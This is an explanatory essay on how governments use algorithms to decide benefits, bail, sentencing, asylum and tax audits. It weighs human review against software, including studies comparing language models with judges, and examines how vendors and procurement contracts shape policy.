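Allegheny County answers many objections to its risk score by saying that a supervisor makes the decision. Lawmakers often rely on human review too. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents, that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Such rules are attractive because they seem to combine the consistency of software with the flexibility of a person.

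Lawmakers may want a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, use discretion when a rule does not fit someone's circumstances, or take responsibility for the decision. They may also think it disrespectful to let a machine alone decide something important about a person. These purposes need different arrangements. Someone checking for data errors needs the original records but may not need to meet the person, while an official can listen respectfully without having any power to change the result. Unlike the official at a *Goldberg* hearing, a reviewer often sees only the file and the software's answer.

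### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software gave no warning, as when a caseworker does not consider a disability category that the software skipped. In an error of commission, someone follows the software's advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker ends benefits because of an income figure that the payslips contradict.

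Green's review of the research found that experts make these errors too, and that the bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of the software's output did not help people use it better, and in some studies increased their trust in wrong advice.

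Much of this research used laypeople or simulated cases, so it should be compared with what officials do at work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes software that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software took eight answers from existing records, such as age and education, and a counsellor entered 16 more after an interview. About a third of people got the third profile, which in practice left most of them with no help, and they could not appeal. Counsellors could change a profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases.

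Changing a profile took more effort than accepting it because the counsellor had to type a justification. The software also displayed a reminder that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect those changes. Counsellors had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how. But at a rate of 0.58%, a counsellor with 234 people would change only one or two profiles.

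In the other cases, some counsellors may have agreed with the computer rather than deferred to it, and they could also influence the profile through the answers they entered. The form offered 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take a job, but homelessness was not one of them. Some counsellors chose the nearest answer, such as "too much competition", while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Jobseekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they could not contest the counsellor's judgment any more than the software's.

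HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reported that some Polish counsellors treated the computer as the final decision-maker, some used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted it to what the jobseeker wanted. A later study of the same system, *How context matters* (2025), concluded that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect whether staff can oversee software. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind the profiling was unconstitutional, and the government stopped using the system a year later, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

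### Judges who see a risk score

Judges have more independence than job counsellors, and they often depart from a computer's advice. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. The aim was to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, but judges had the final say. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who scored just below and just above the cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the recommendation probably caused the difference. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

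The tool shifted jail and prison terms from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants without reducing the total, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was judges' leniency toward young defendants. Youth is a strong predictor of crime, so young defendants get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

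These overrides look like mistakes only if the sole purpose of sentencing is to prevent reoffending. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old may understand the score and still reject the recommendation. Other overrides are harder to defend. The tool had no detectable effect on racial gaps statewide, but the gaps widened in the courts where it had the most influence. This was partly because judges there were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

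Officials may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. In Kentucky, judges setting bail could already see whether software rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that such releases increased by about 50%, although the software's predictions did not change. Some judges may have ignored the ratings until the new law required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in such releases in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

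Albright suggests that the recommendation left judges with less blame for a visible mistake, because they could share it with the legislature after the law changed. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but no one can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. Judges had released 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail before the law, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). A 50% increase brings this to 48%, so judges still rejected the recommendation about half the time.

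Fear of blame could have the opposite effect in a benefits office. Caseworkers may have to explain their decision if they dismiss a fraud flag and the claimant turns out to be cheating, but they can blame the software if they follow a flag that turns out to be wrong.

### When overrides add errors

The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of whether review works. Let p be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces errors only if p × c is greater than (1 − p) × s.

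Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones. That removes 40 errors but adds 45, so the total rises to 105. If the software made only 10 errors, the same reviewer would correct four and add about 50. Better software therefore makes it harder for a reviewer to reduce errors. Green notes that agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it.

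Hearings have an advantage here, because people who object are more likely to have received a wrong decision. If 100 people object and the software was wrong about 50 of them, this reviewer would correct 20 of the wrong decisions and wrongly change two or three of the right ones. But review on request does not help people who do not know they can ask for it, and it often comes after the harm has begun.

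### Should the agency justify the software first?

Green also argues that the promise of human review makes bad software easier to accept. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. If a score may never change a sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it may change one, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

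Human review can also shift blame to people with little power. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. But the department's leaders had chosen the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would instead require an agency to justify its software before using it. The agency would publish a report showing that the decision is suitable for software, and that the software is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If officials are to oversee the software, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can do so. Developers would test this on laypeople and then on practitioners in a laboratory. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance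 technology.

Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the software's role would depend on how reliable it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Reliable software could make routine decisions almost alone, since too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. If the software was unreliable and the decision needed a lot of discretion, people would decide alone. In cases between these two, people would also decide alone unless research showed that the software helped them.

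This process might have exposed Robodebt's averaging method before it produced any debts, although officials who misled the Ombudsman could have misled a public review too. The process could also delay useful tools. In doubtful cases, Green would leave the decision to people, but no one requires an agency to prove that its existing staff decide well. The Colorado child welfare trial produced the kind of evidence Green asks for, but that evidence came from real families, whereas his process would require successful laboratory tests first.

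In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also criticise the careless use of human reviewers, but they think regulators can make the arrangement work. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that software lacks something people have, such as flexibility, and add a person to supply it. But a person and software working together have different problems from either working alone.

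They propose instead that regulators decide what the person is there to do and then regulate the whole system so that the person can do it. They draw on human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. In a benefits office, for example, a regulator who wants reviewers to catch errors would have to consider their caseload, the design of their screens and their access to records. A regulator who wants someone to take responsibility would have to make sure that person could reject the software's answer.

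Green is open to better design and cites experiments in which people used software better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The main disagreement is over what to assume when evidence is missing. Green would presume that review does not work until the agency proves otherwise. That seems the safer assumption where a wrong decision can take away someone's income or liberty, because a reviewer's job that is well designed on paper may work very differently when 234 people are waiting.

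### Is there a right to a human decision?

People may want a human to decide even when software is accurate. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examined whether the law should give them a right to this, and observed that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq considered the possible justifications for the right and found each inadequate. On this view, people should have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

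Accuracy is a weak basis for a general right to a human decision, since software sometimes makes fewer mistakes than officials. A person's interest in giving evidence and receiving reasons is a stronger basis, but an agency can meet much of that interest without having an official decide every case. Human officials also sometimes fail to meet it, as in *Goldberg*. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the existing European right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and recommends other ways to support human agency.

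One reply is that comparing error rates leaves out part of what matters. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. An official who is about to cut a disabled man's care can hear from him what the cut would mean, and has to answer him. This argument supports a hearing much more strongly than it supports review by someone he never meets. Even a meeting may not be enough, since some Polish jobseekers met a counsellor in person without realising that the interview was for profiling.

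The other reply concerns discretion. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but argues that ethical judgments about individual circumstances still require a person. Virginia's judges made such a judgment when they were lenient with young defendants. Lawmakers could write that leniency into the recommendations, but they can't write in exceptions for circumstances nobody anticipated. This supports a right to reach an official with the power to make an exception, which is narrower than the right Huq rejects.

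### When review changes outcomes

Reviewers need enough time to form their own view. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that five minutes was too little for Polish counsellors to explore someone's situation, and that Nevada hoped to cut the time for each unemployment ruling from three hours to five minutes by having AI draft it.

Reviewers also need information that the software did not use or may have got wrong, such as the original records that Allegheny's screeners could open. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary has little basis for disagreeing with it.

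Reviewers must also have the authority to change the result, which the Arkansas nurses lacked. But authority alone is not enough, because a judge who is free to override a score may do so more readily for white defendants.

Disagreeing with the software should not bring the reviewer more work or scrutiny than agreeing with it. Under Nevada's plan, a referee who agrees with the AI just signs the decision, while the agency investigates any disagreement. Dropping the requirement to explain overrides could make biased overrides harder to detect. An agency could instead ask for brief reasons whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees, and audit a random sample of both kinds of decision.

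Agencies can check whether these conditions are working. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control. An agency could give a sample of cases to a second official who cannot see the software's answer, then investigate the cases where the two officials disagree. If the investigation finds a fault in the software, the agency should reopen every decision the fault affected, including those a reviewer approved.

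## Can algorithms decide cases more fairly than officials?

A human reviewer helps only if officials judge cases well, and in some offices the result depends heavily on who hears the case. A 2011 study of the fifteen most active disability judges in one Social Security office found grant rates ranging from under 10% to over 90%.

Asylum judges differ just as much. TRAC, a nonprofit research project that publishes US immigration court data, found the widest gap in San Francisco, where one judge granted 97.1% of asylum applications and another granted 4.8% over the six years to August 2025. If both heard similar cases and half of the applicants deserved asylum, the first judge wrongly granted it in at least 47% of cases and the second wrongly refused it in at least 45%. If a different share deserved asylum, each judge's error rate would change, but the two rates would still add up to at least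 92 percentage points.

The two judges probably heard different mixes of cases. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), denial rates also depend on applicants' nationality, whether they have a lawyer and whether they are in detention. But the gaps have lasted a long time. TRAC found that denial rates among New York judges already ranged from 9.5% to 91.6% in 2007.

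Human decisions are also slow, as the long wait in *Mathews* and the Dutch compensation office's missed deadlines showed. An agency's speed depends on its staff. After the US government fired many immigration judges, asylum decisions fell to about 8,800 a month in late 2025, and they passed 14,000 in June 2026 only after the government had hired replacements. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many of these asylum decisions are wrong, and the same is true of the disability decisions in *Mathews*.

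### The legal case for automation

The law professor Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US agencies could lawfully use machine learning, software that finds its own patterns in data, to make decisions. They thought careful use would satisfy existing law on delegation, due process, discrimination and transparency. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese added that software might serve the aims of administrative law better than officials do. Coglianese and Alicia Lai argued in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that algorithms should be compared with real officials, who have their own biases and limits.

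Officials are opaque too, since no one can inspect a judge's mind, and the law has never required agencies to give exhaustive reasons. Coglianese compares software to a thermometer. An agency that penalises a company for storing food too warm must show that its thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could disclose an algorithm's type, its purpose and the data it processes, then show that it works at least as well as the current process.

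On this argument, due process requires accuracy at a reasonable cost. Software does not change what a claimant stands to lose, but it is expected to reduce errors and costs, so it should do well on the other two factors of the Mathews test.

An agency can also run thousands of old cases through software, look for bias and adjust the model, which it cannot do with a judge. Developers have to state the system's objective in mathematical terms, which may force lawmakers to be clearer about what they want. Software has no private interests, so no one can bribe it, although its designers still need oversight.

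Coglianese expects courts to accept such systems under existing law. The Supreme Court has told judges to be "most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. The agency would still have to explain the system's purpose, show that it considered the main design options and prove that the system works as intended. In 2024 the Court overruled *Chevron*, one of the precedents Coglianese cited, but that case was about who interprets unclear statutes, not about technical findings.

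Coglianese worries most that automated decisions will lack empathy. The Mathews test weighs errors and costs, but not whether anyone listened. He opposes a right to a human decision because it would preserve human mistakes. Instead, courts could require agencies to offer people with a lot at stake a chance to talk to someone who listens and helps. Automation might free up staff for this, since by one estimate federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

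An agency might instead keep the savings, as Australia planned to do with Robodebt. His proposal would protect people's ability to contest decisions only if the sympathetic employee could correct an error or send the case to someone who could.

### When no one sees the outcome

The best-known evidence that software can outperform judges comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied arrests in New York City, where judges had to estimate whether a defendant would miss court if released. The researchers trained software to make the same prediction and simulated what would have happened if its predictions had determined who was released. Missed court dates could have fallen by up to 25% without jailing more people, or the jail population could have fallen by up to 42% without more missed court dates. Either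 change could also have reduced racial disparities.

No one knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. Suppose two defendants have identical records, and the judge releases the one whose family has come to support him. Software that learns only from the released defendant will rate the jailed one as equally safe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

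Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to partly solve the problem of not knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released. They started with people released by lenient judges, whose outcomes were known, and had the software choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. They then compared its results with the strict judge's. They could not use this method to learn about defendants whom even lenient judges jailed. Their simulation also assumed that judges would follow the software, but judges in Virginia and Kentucky often did not.

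Many agency decisions have no such outcome to predict. Courts can see whether a released defendant comes to court, but when an official refuses a disability claim, no later event clearly shows whether the refusal was right. Developers would probably have to train the software on officials' past decisions. If one judge grants 10% of claims and another grants 90%, software trained on both may grant claims at a rate somewhere in between. Claimants would get more consistent decisions, but there would be no evidence that the decisions were more often correct.

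Asylum cases show how much an algorithm's decisions could depend on which past decisions it was trained on. Immigration judges granted more than half of applications for part of President Biden's term, but they denied 94% in June 2026, according to TRAC. Many of the judges were new, because 279 had resigned or lost their jobs in under two years. But of 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the beginning. Software trained on the 2026 decisions would learn a much harsher standard than software trained on those from 2021. If every judge denied 94% of cases, the differences between judges would disappear, but the decisions would not necessarily be fairer.

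### Language models that follow the law

Large language models, a form of generative AI, do not have to learn from one agency's past decisions. Researchers can give them a legal dispute with an expected answer and compare their answers with those of judges.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026; first released in 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The original researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which should have been irrelevant, and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. When the ruling supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. Only about 40% of the judges did so, compared with about 91% of law students. But only a handful of judges decided each version of the case, and the earlier ruling was not binding,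 so the judges who departed from it did not necessarily get the law wrong.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-5 on a dispute in which a judge had to decide which state's law applied to a car crash. A badly injured woman had suffered $750,000 in losses such as pain and disfigurement. One state capped compensation for these losses at $250,000, and another had no cap. In some versions of the case, a fixed rule required the judge to apply the law of the state where the crash happened. In others, a looser standard required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both parties lived.

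GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges gave it in 52% of cases. The judges applied the cap on compensation in 31% of cases, although it was part of the expected answer in 46%. They may have thought it unjust to deny the woman full compensation.

Posner and Saran doubt that all these departures were errors, because the looser standard leaves room for judgment. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Another limit is that everyone received written findings of fact, whereas a disability hearing may depend on whether the official believes a claimant's account of her pain. The results also depend on the model, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5 but two less capable models gave the expected answer only half the time.

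Society may not want judges to follow rules strictly. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes a lecture in which Posner noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His doubt applies more to appeal courts, which help to develop the law, than to an office that checks incomes against a limit. A clerk who ignores the limit out of sympathy is breaking the statute. But when a statute requires officials to consider hardship or good cause, a decision-maker has to use judgment to follow the law.

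### Accurate in general, wrong about one person

In the war crimes experiment, the judges treated sympathetic defendants better, but none of their written reasons mentioned sympathy. This is good evidence that officials' stated reasons can omit what influenced their decisions. As Posner pointed out, the reasons a language model writes may also not be what led to its answer.

But a claimant needs to know the facts and the rule used in her own case, not what anyone was thinking. She cannot learn these from proof that the software is right about most people.

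The comparison with a thermometer is also limited, because a food company can check the agency's reading with its own thermometer, but the subpostmasters could not get the records they needed to check Horizon. If US courts defer to an agency's general evidence of accuracy, they should still let a claimant see and dispute the data in her own case.

The Idaho and Arkansas cases partly support Coglianese's claim that existing law can handle automation, because judges there used ordinary rules on due process and public notice to stop faulty systems. But the Idaho ruling came five years after the budget cuts and required a class action.

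### Whom should the tax authority audit?

Even an accurate prediction can be unfair if the agency predicts the wrong thing. The clearest evidence comes from a study of audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from people's names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

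Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low to moderate incomes. An audit can be hard on them because the IRS usually withholds the refund until the audit ends, and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't send proof by the deadline.

The IRS chose most of these audits automatically and did not use race. Its main program for auditing claimants looked for people who had claimed too much in credits. The researchers asked what would have happened if it had looked for the largest total amount of underreported tax instead. They could answer this because the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers for research, which reveals underreporting among people its algorithm would not have picked. They compared several ways of choosing the same number of credit claimants to audit:

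| How the IRS chooses whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual method, 2014 returns | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, with perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total underreported tax, with perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap in who was selected reversed depending on whether the search targeted underreported tax or overclaimed credits. The people who underreported the most tax were disproportionately non-Black. They often had business income and hid so much of it that they seemed poor enough to qualify for the credit. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim, so a search for overclaimed credits selected more of them.

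Even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, it would have audited Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others. Prediction errors widened the gap further.

The IRS had reasons to focus on these credits, which the government treats as especially prone to improper payments and the agency can check cheaply by post. Looking for total underreported tax would find more money, but the audits would cost more because staff would have to examine business income and deductions. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half. Whether the agency should try to protect the credits, collect the most revenue or spread audits more evenly is a policy choice that no test of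 accuracy can settle.

The study also supports Coglianese's point about testing, since researchers can rerun an algorithm with a different goal, which they couldn't do with thousands of human decisions. But the researchers needed confidential tax data and the results of nearly 72,000 random audits, and a taxpayer who receives an audit letter has neither.

In a September 2023 letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) said it had changed how its scoring used information about where children live. It began using a new scoring model in 2024 and planned to test two others. But TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspectorate, found that the agency had not set measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The audit also reported that records used to confirm who a child's parents are lacked Social Security numbers more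 often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers, which made their claims harder to verify.

### The same error rate, different victims

An average error rate can also hide who suffers from the errors. In an invented example, 100 officials each decide 1,000 benefit claims and get 10% of them wrong, making 10,000 errors in 100,000 cases. Of the 100,000 claimants, 10,000 have irregular pay. The officials' errors are spread evenly across claimants, so 1,000 of those with irregular pay get a wrong decision.

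The agency then replaces the officials with software that also gets 10% of cases wrong. The software cannot handle irregular pay, so it gets all 10,000 of those cases wrong and all the others right. Someone with irregular pay is now certain to get a wrong decision, instead of having a one-in-ten chance of one. A court applying the Mathews test could treat the two systems as equally accurate because their average error rates are the same.

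The difference also affects appeals. If all 10,000 people who were wrongly decided against by an official go to a second official, who also errs in 10% of cases but independently of the first, only 1,000 errors remain. If the agency instead reviews 10,000 wrong software decisions by running the same software again, all 10,000 remain, so those claimants need a reviewer who does not share the software's fault.

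If one software fault affects all 10,000 cases, a single correction could fix them, which would be much easier than retraining 100 officials who make different mistakes. But someone has to find the fault by comparing results between groups, and the agency has to be willing to correct it. Australia's welfare departments were unwilling to do so during Robodebt.

Human errors also cluster to some extent, because officials share instructions, training and prejudices. The car crash experiment shows both patterns. The judges' success ranged from 18% to 100% depending on the version of the case, though each version had only a few judges. On average, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, did about as well as the judges, giving the expected answer in 50% of cases compared with their 52%. But it was right every time under the looser standard and wrong every time under the fixed rule.

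### What would a fair comparison require?

To compare officials with software, researchers should have both decide the same cases, chosen at random from the agency's real work and including files with missing or wrong data. A panel of experts could decide each case from the full record without seeing either answer. If the experts disagree, the researchers should record that the law allows more than one answer instead of counting one side as wrong. If the system predicts an event, such as whether an investigation will find fraud, the agency also needs outcomes for some randomly chosen people.

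Before the test, the agency should state its goal and how serious each kind of error is. Software could cut total errors from 10% to 8% by refusing every doubtful claim, but the people wrongly refused might lose their only income. The agency should therefore count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, and do the same for errors in each group likely to have unusual records. The public should have a say in the goal, because it can determine who bears the burden, as it did with tax audits.

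Researchers should also compare the complete procedures, including letters, appeals, delays and costs. A system that makes fewer initial errors could still leave more people with wrong decisions if they cannot understand its letters. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 1,000 people and 600 win on appeal, while software wrongly refuses 700 and only 100 win. The software makes fewer errors at first but leaves 600 people without benefits they are owed, compared with 400 under the officials.

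Software should be compared with officials who have reasonable caseloads and regular checks on their decisions, not just with an overloaded office. Otherwise an agency might credit software with an improvement that hiring more staff could have achieved. The answer may also differ between tasks. Software might be better at checking incomes against a limit but worse at judging whether someone's pain prevents them from working, so success at the first task would not justify using it for the second.

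## How much policy is set by vendors and contracts?

Most American agencies buy their software instead of writing it. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that commercial vendors had supplied more than half of the AI tools in federal agencies, and the share is probably higher in states and cities, which have fewer technical staff. An agency that buys a system also adopts the choices its developers made, such as what to predict and which errors to tolerate.

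### Policy bought as a product

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argued that many of these choices are policy, but that agencies buy the software containing them under rules written for ordinary goods. US purchasing rules are meant to secure a good price, honest bidding and competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts contracts from public notice and comment, so an agency doesn't have to seek public comment before buying software that applies an eligibility rule in a new way.

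One of their examples is a system the US Department of Agriculture used to look for fraud in food stamp transactions. In 2002 the department barred several shops with mostly Muslim East African customers from accepting food stamps. The system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart, totals in even dollars, and households that made several unusually large purchases in a month. But many of these customers had no transport and shopped in groups. They bought halal meat in bulk, sometimes a whole goat, and ordered it by the dollar instead of the pound. Using one model of normal shopping for everyone was a policy choice, and because of it these families lost shops that met their religious needs.

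The theory behind a model can be a policy choice too. Dozens of police departments bought PredPol, which predicts crime with a model developed for earthquakes. It assumes that one crime sets off others nearby, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case, the courts could not determine how the COMPAS risk score used gender. The state said the software compared each offender with others of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that officials had deliberated about how to use gender, and concluded that the state had left the decision to the vendor. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question, but advised against taking the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear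 it.

Wisconsin was not unusual. Researchers asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most agencies didn't even have a record of the problem the model was supposed to solve.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make these choices the way they make other policy, with expert reasons on the record and a role for the public. *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, in The Regulatory Review, notes that they don't ask for this with every technology purchase. They also accept that an agency without engineers may buy a finished product because it couldn't design one. Their argument is strongest when officials don't know they are making a choice. If officials write a formula and a company only codes it, the agency has still set the policy,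 though the public may not see it.

### How an agency loses control

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven cities. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. The interviews show how cities lose control at each stage of a purchase, though the sample leans toward large cities and includes no vendors.

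An agency can lose control at the start by not specifying what it needs. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give false answers. Agencies often acquire tools without any specification. Employees can buy cheap tools with a purchasing card, accept them as donations, or reuse a contract that another government negotiated. Johnson and colleagues concluded that agencies acquire most AI in one of these ways. Cities use price limits to reserve scrutiny for risky purchases, but cheap tools can also do harm. For example, one employee used a free transcription service that could have exposed residents' information.

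Vendors also set policy through default settings. They added AI features to software that cities already relied on, and staff in several cities struggled to turn them off. The vendor's default then becomes the city's practice, although nobody in the city chose it.

Vendors also withheld information as trade secrets, including accuracy figures for different demographic groups. A coalition of public agencies has written a 23-question form for vendors, but *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that agencies struggle to interpret the answers. An employee in one of the seven cities asked vendors for a standard measure of how well their models fitted the data, but could not tell whether the figures were good.

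After signing a contract, an agency that wants to change the software may have to submit a change request, and the vendor estimates the time and price. In Kentucky, a fault that blocked people's online Medicaid applications took 10 months and $522,455 to fix. The longer a vendor runs a system, the fewer public employees may know how it works, which weakens the agency's position in the next negotiation.

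Some cities kept more control. When a vendor told one IT director that basic performance data was proprietary, she used her authority under city policy to refuse the purchase. In other cities, the people who reviewed AI could not block purchases, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

Payment terms and performance targets can shape decisions even when the contract doesn't change the eligibility rules. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks described the best-known example in *Automating Inequality* (2018). In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise how people applied for Medicaid, food stamps and cash aid. Call centres and online forms replaced much of the work of local caseworkers. Staff took the next task in a queue instead of following particular families.

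A missing document or a missed telephone interview could lead to a refusal for "failure to cooperate". Between 2006 and 2008 the state refused more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before automation. Some people applied more than once, and the recession increased demand, so the figure does not measure wrongful refusals. But Eubanks found that speed targets gave call-centre workers a reason to close cases too early. A worker could meet a deadline by refusing an application and telling the applicant to reapply.

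Indiana cancelled its contract with IBM in 2009, and the two sued each other. The state's supreme court ruled in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract, and a trial court later awarded the state $78 million. Applicants were not parties to the contract and had to bring their own case, *Perdue v. Gargano*, in which the same supreme court held in 2012 that the refusal notices violated due process because they did not adequately explain the reason.

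### Who runs Michigan's Bridges system?

Twenty-five states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run the systems that decide Medicaid eligibility, in contracts worth at least $6 billion, according to WUSF's *Senators press Deloitte, other contractors on errors in Medicaid eligibility systems*. These states include Tennessee and Florida, where federal judges have found the eligibility notices unlawful.

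Michigan's system, called Bridges, also handles food stamps. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* puts Deloitte's contracts there at roughly $768 million since 2006. The first was worth about $70 million. In 2010 the state's auditor reported that the contractor had not given the state the knowledge and skills to run Bridges itself, and that this had raised the cost by $50 million. The auditor also blamed the state agencies for managing the project badly.

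The state says it can now operate Bridges independently, but its latest contract with Deloitte, for $197.4 million, runs until 2030. In its bid documents, Deloitte cited its history with Bridges as a reason to hire it again. A competitor would have to learn the system first, so the knowledge Deloitte gained at public expense helps it keep the work.

Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare form of arthritis, applied in August 2025 for a Medicaid program for disabled people who work. The state denied her application in September, saying she was not disabled and earned too much. Her lawyer believes Bridges failed to register her disability, even though the state already had the information, and so counted all of her earnings instead of half. Noon paid for her medicines herself until the state reversed the decision in January 2026.

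Another problem affected people who had long received Medicaid because of a disability. In September 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers warned the state that some of these people were being moved automatically into Plan First, which covers little beyond family planning. The state sent Deloitte a change request, and since January 2025 Bridges has had to check every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First. The health department at first told reporters there had been no problem. When the reporters showed it the lobbyist's email, it said it had made the change to address advocates' concerns, "not to correct system errors".

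Deloitte says it found no anomalies that routinely deny Medicaid to disabled people, and that states own these systems, specify how they work and direct their operation. This fairly describes who has legal authority. A state can order a change, as Michigan did, and has to answer in court for the result. But officials have little practical control over a system they own if they need the contractor to find out why it refused someone. Noon's lawyer could not get a meeting with state officials to ask about the underlying fault, and neither the state nor Deloitte would answer reporters' detailed questions about the case.

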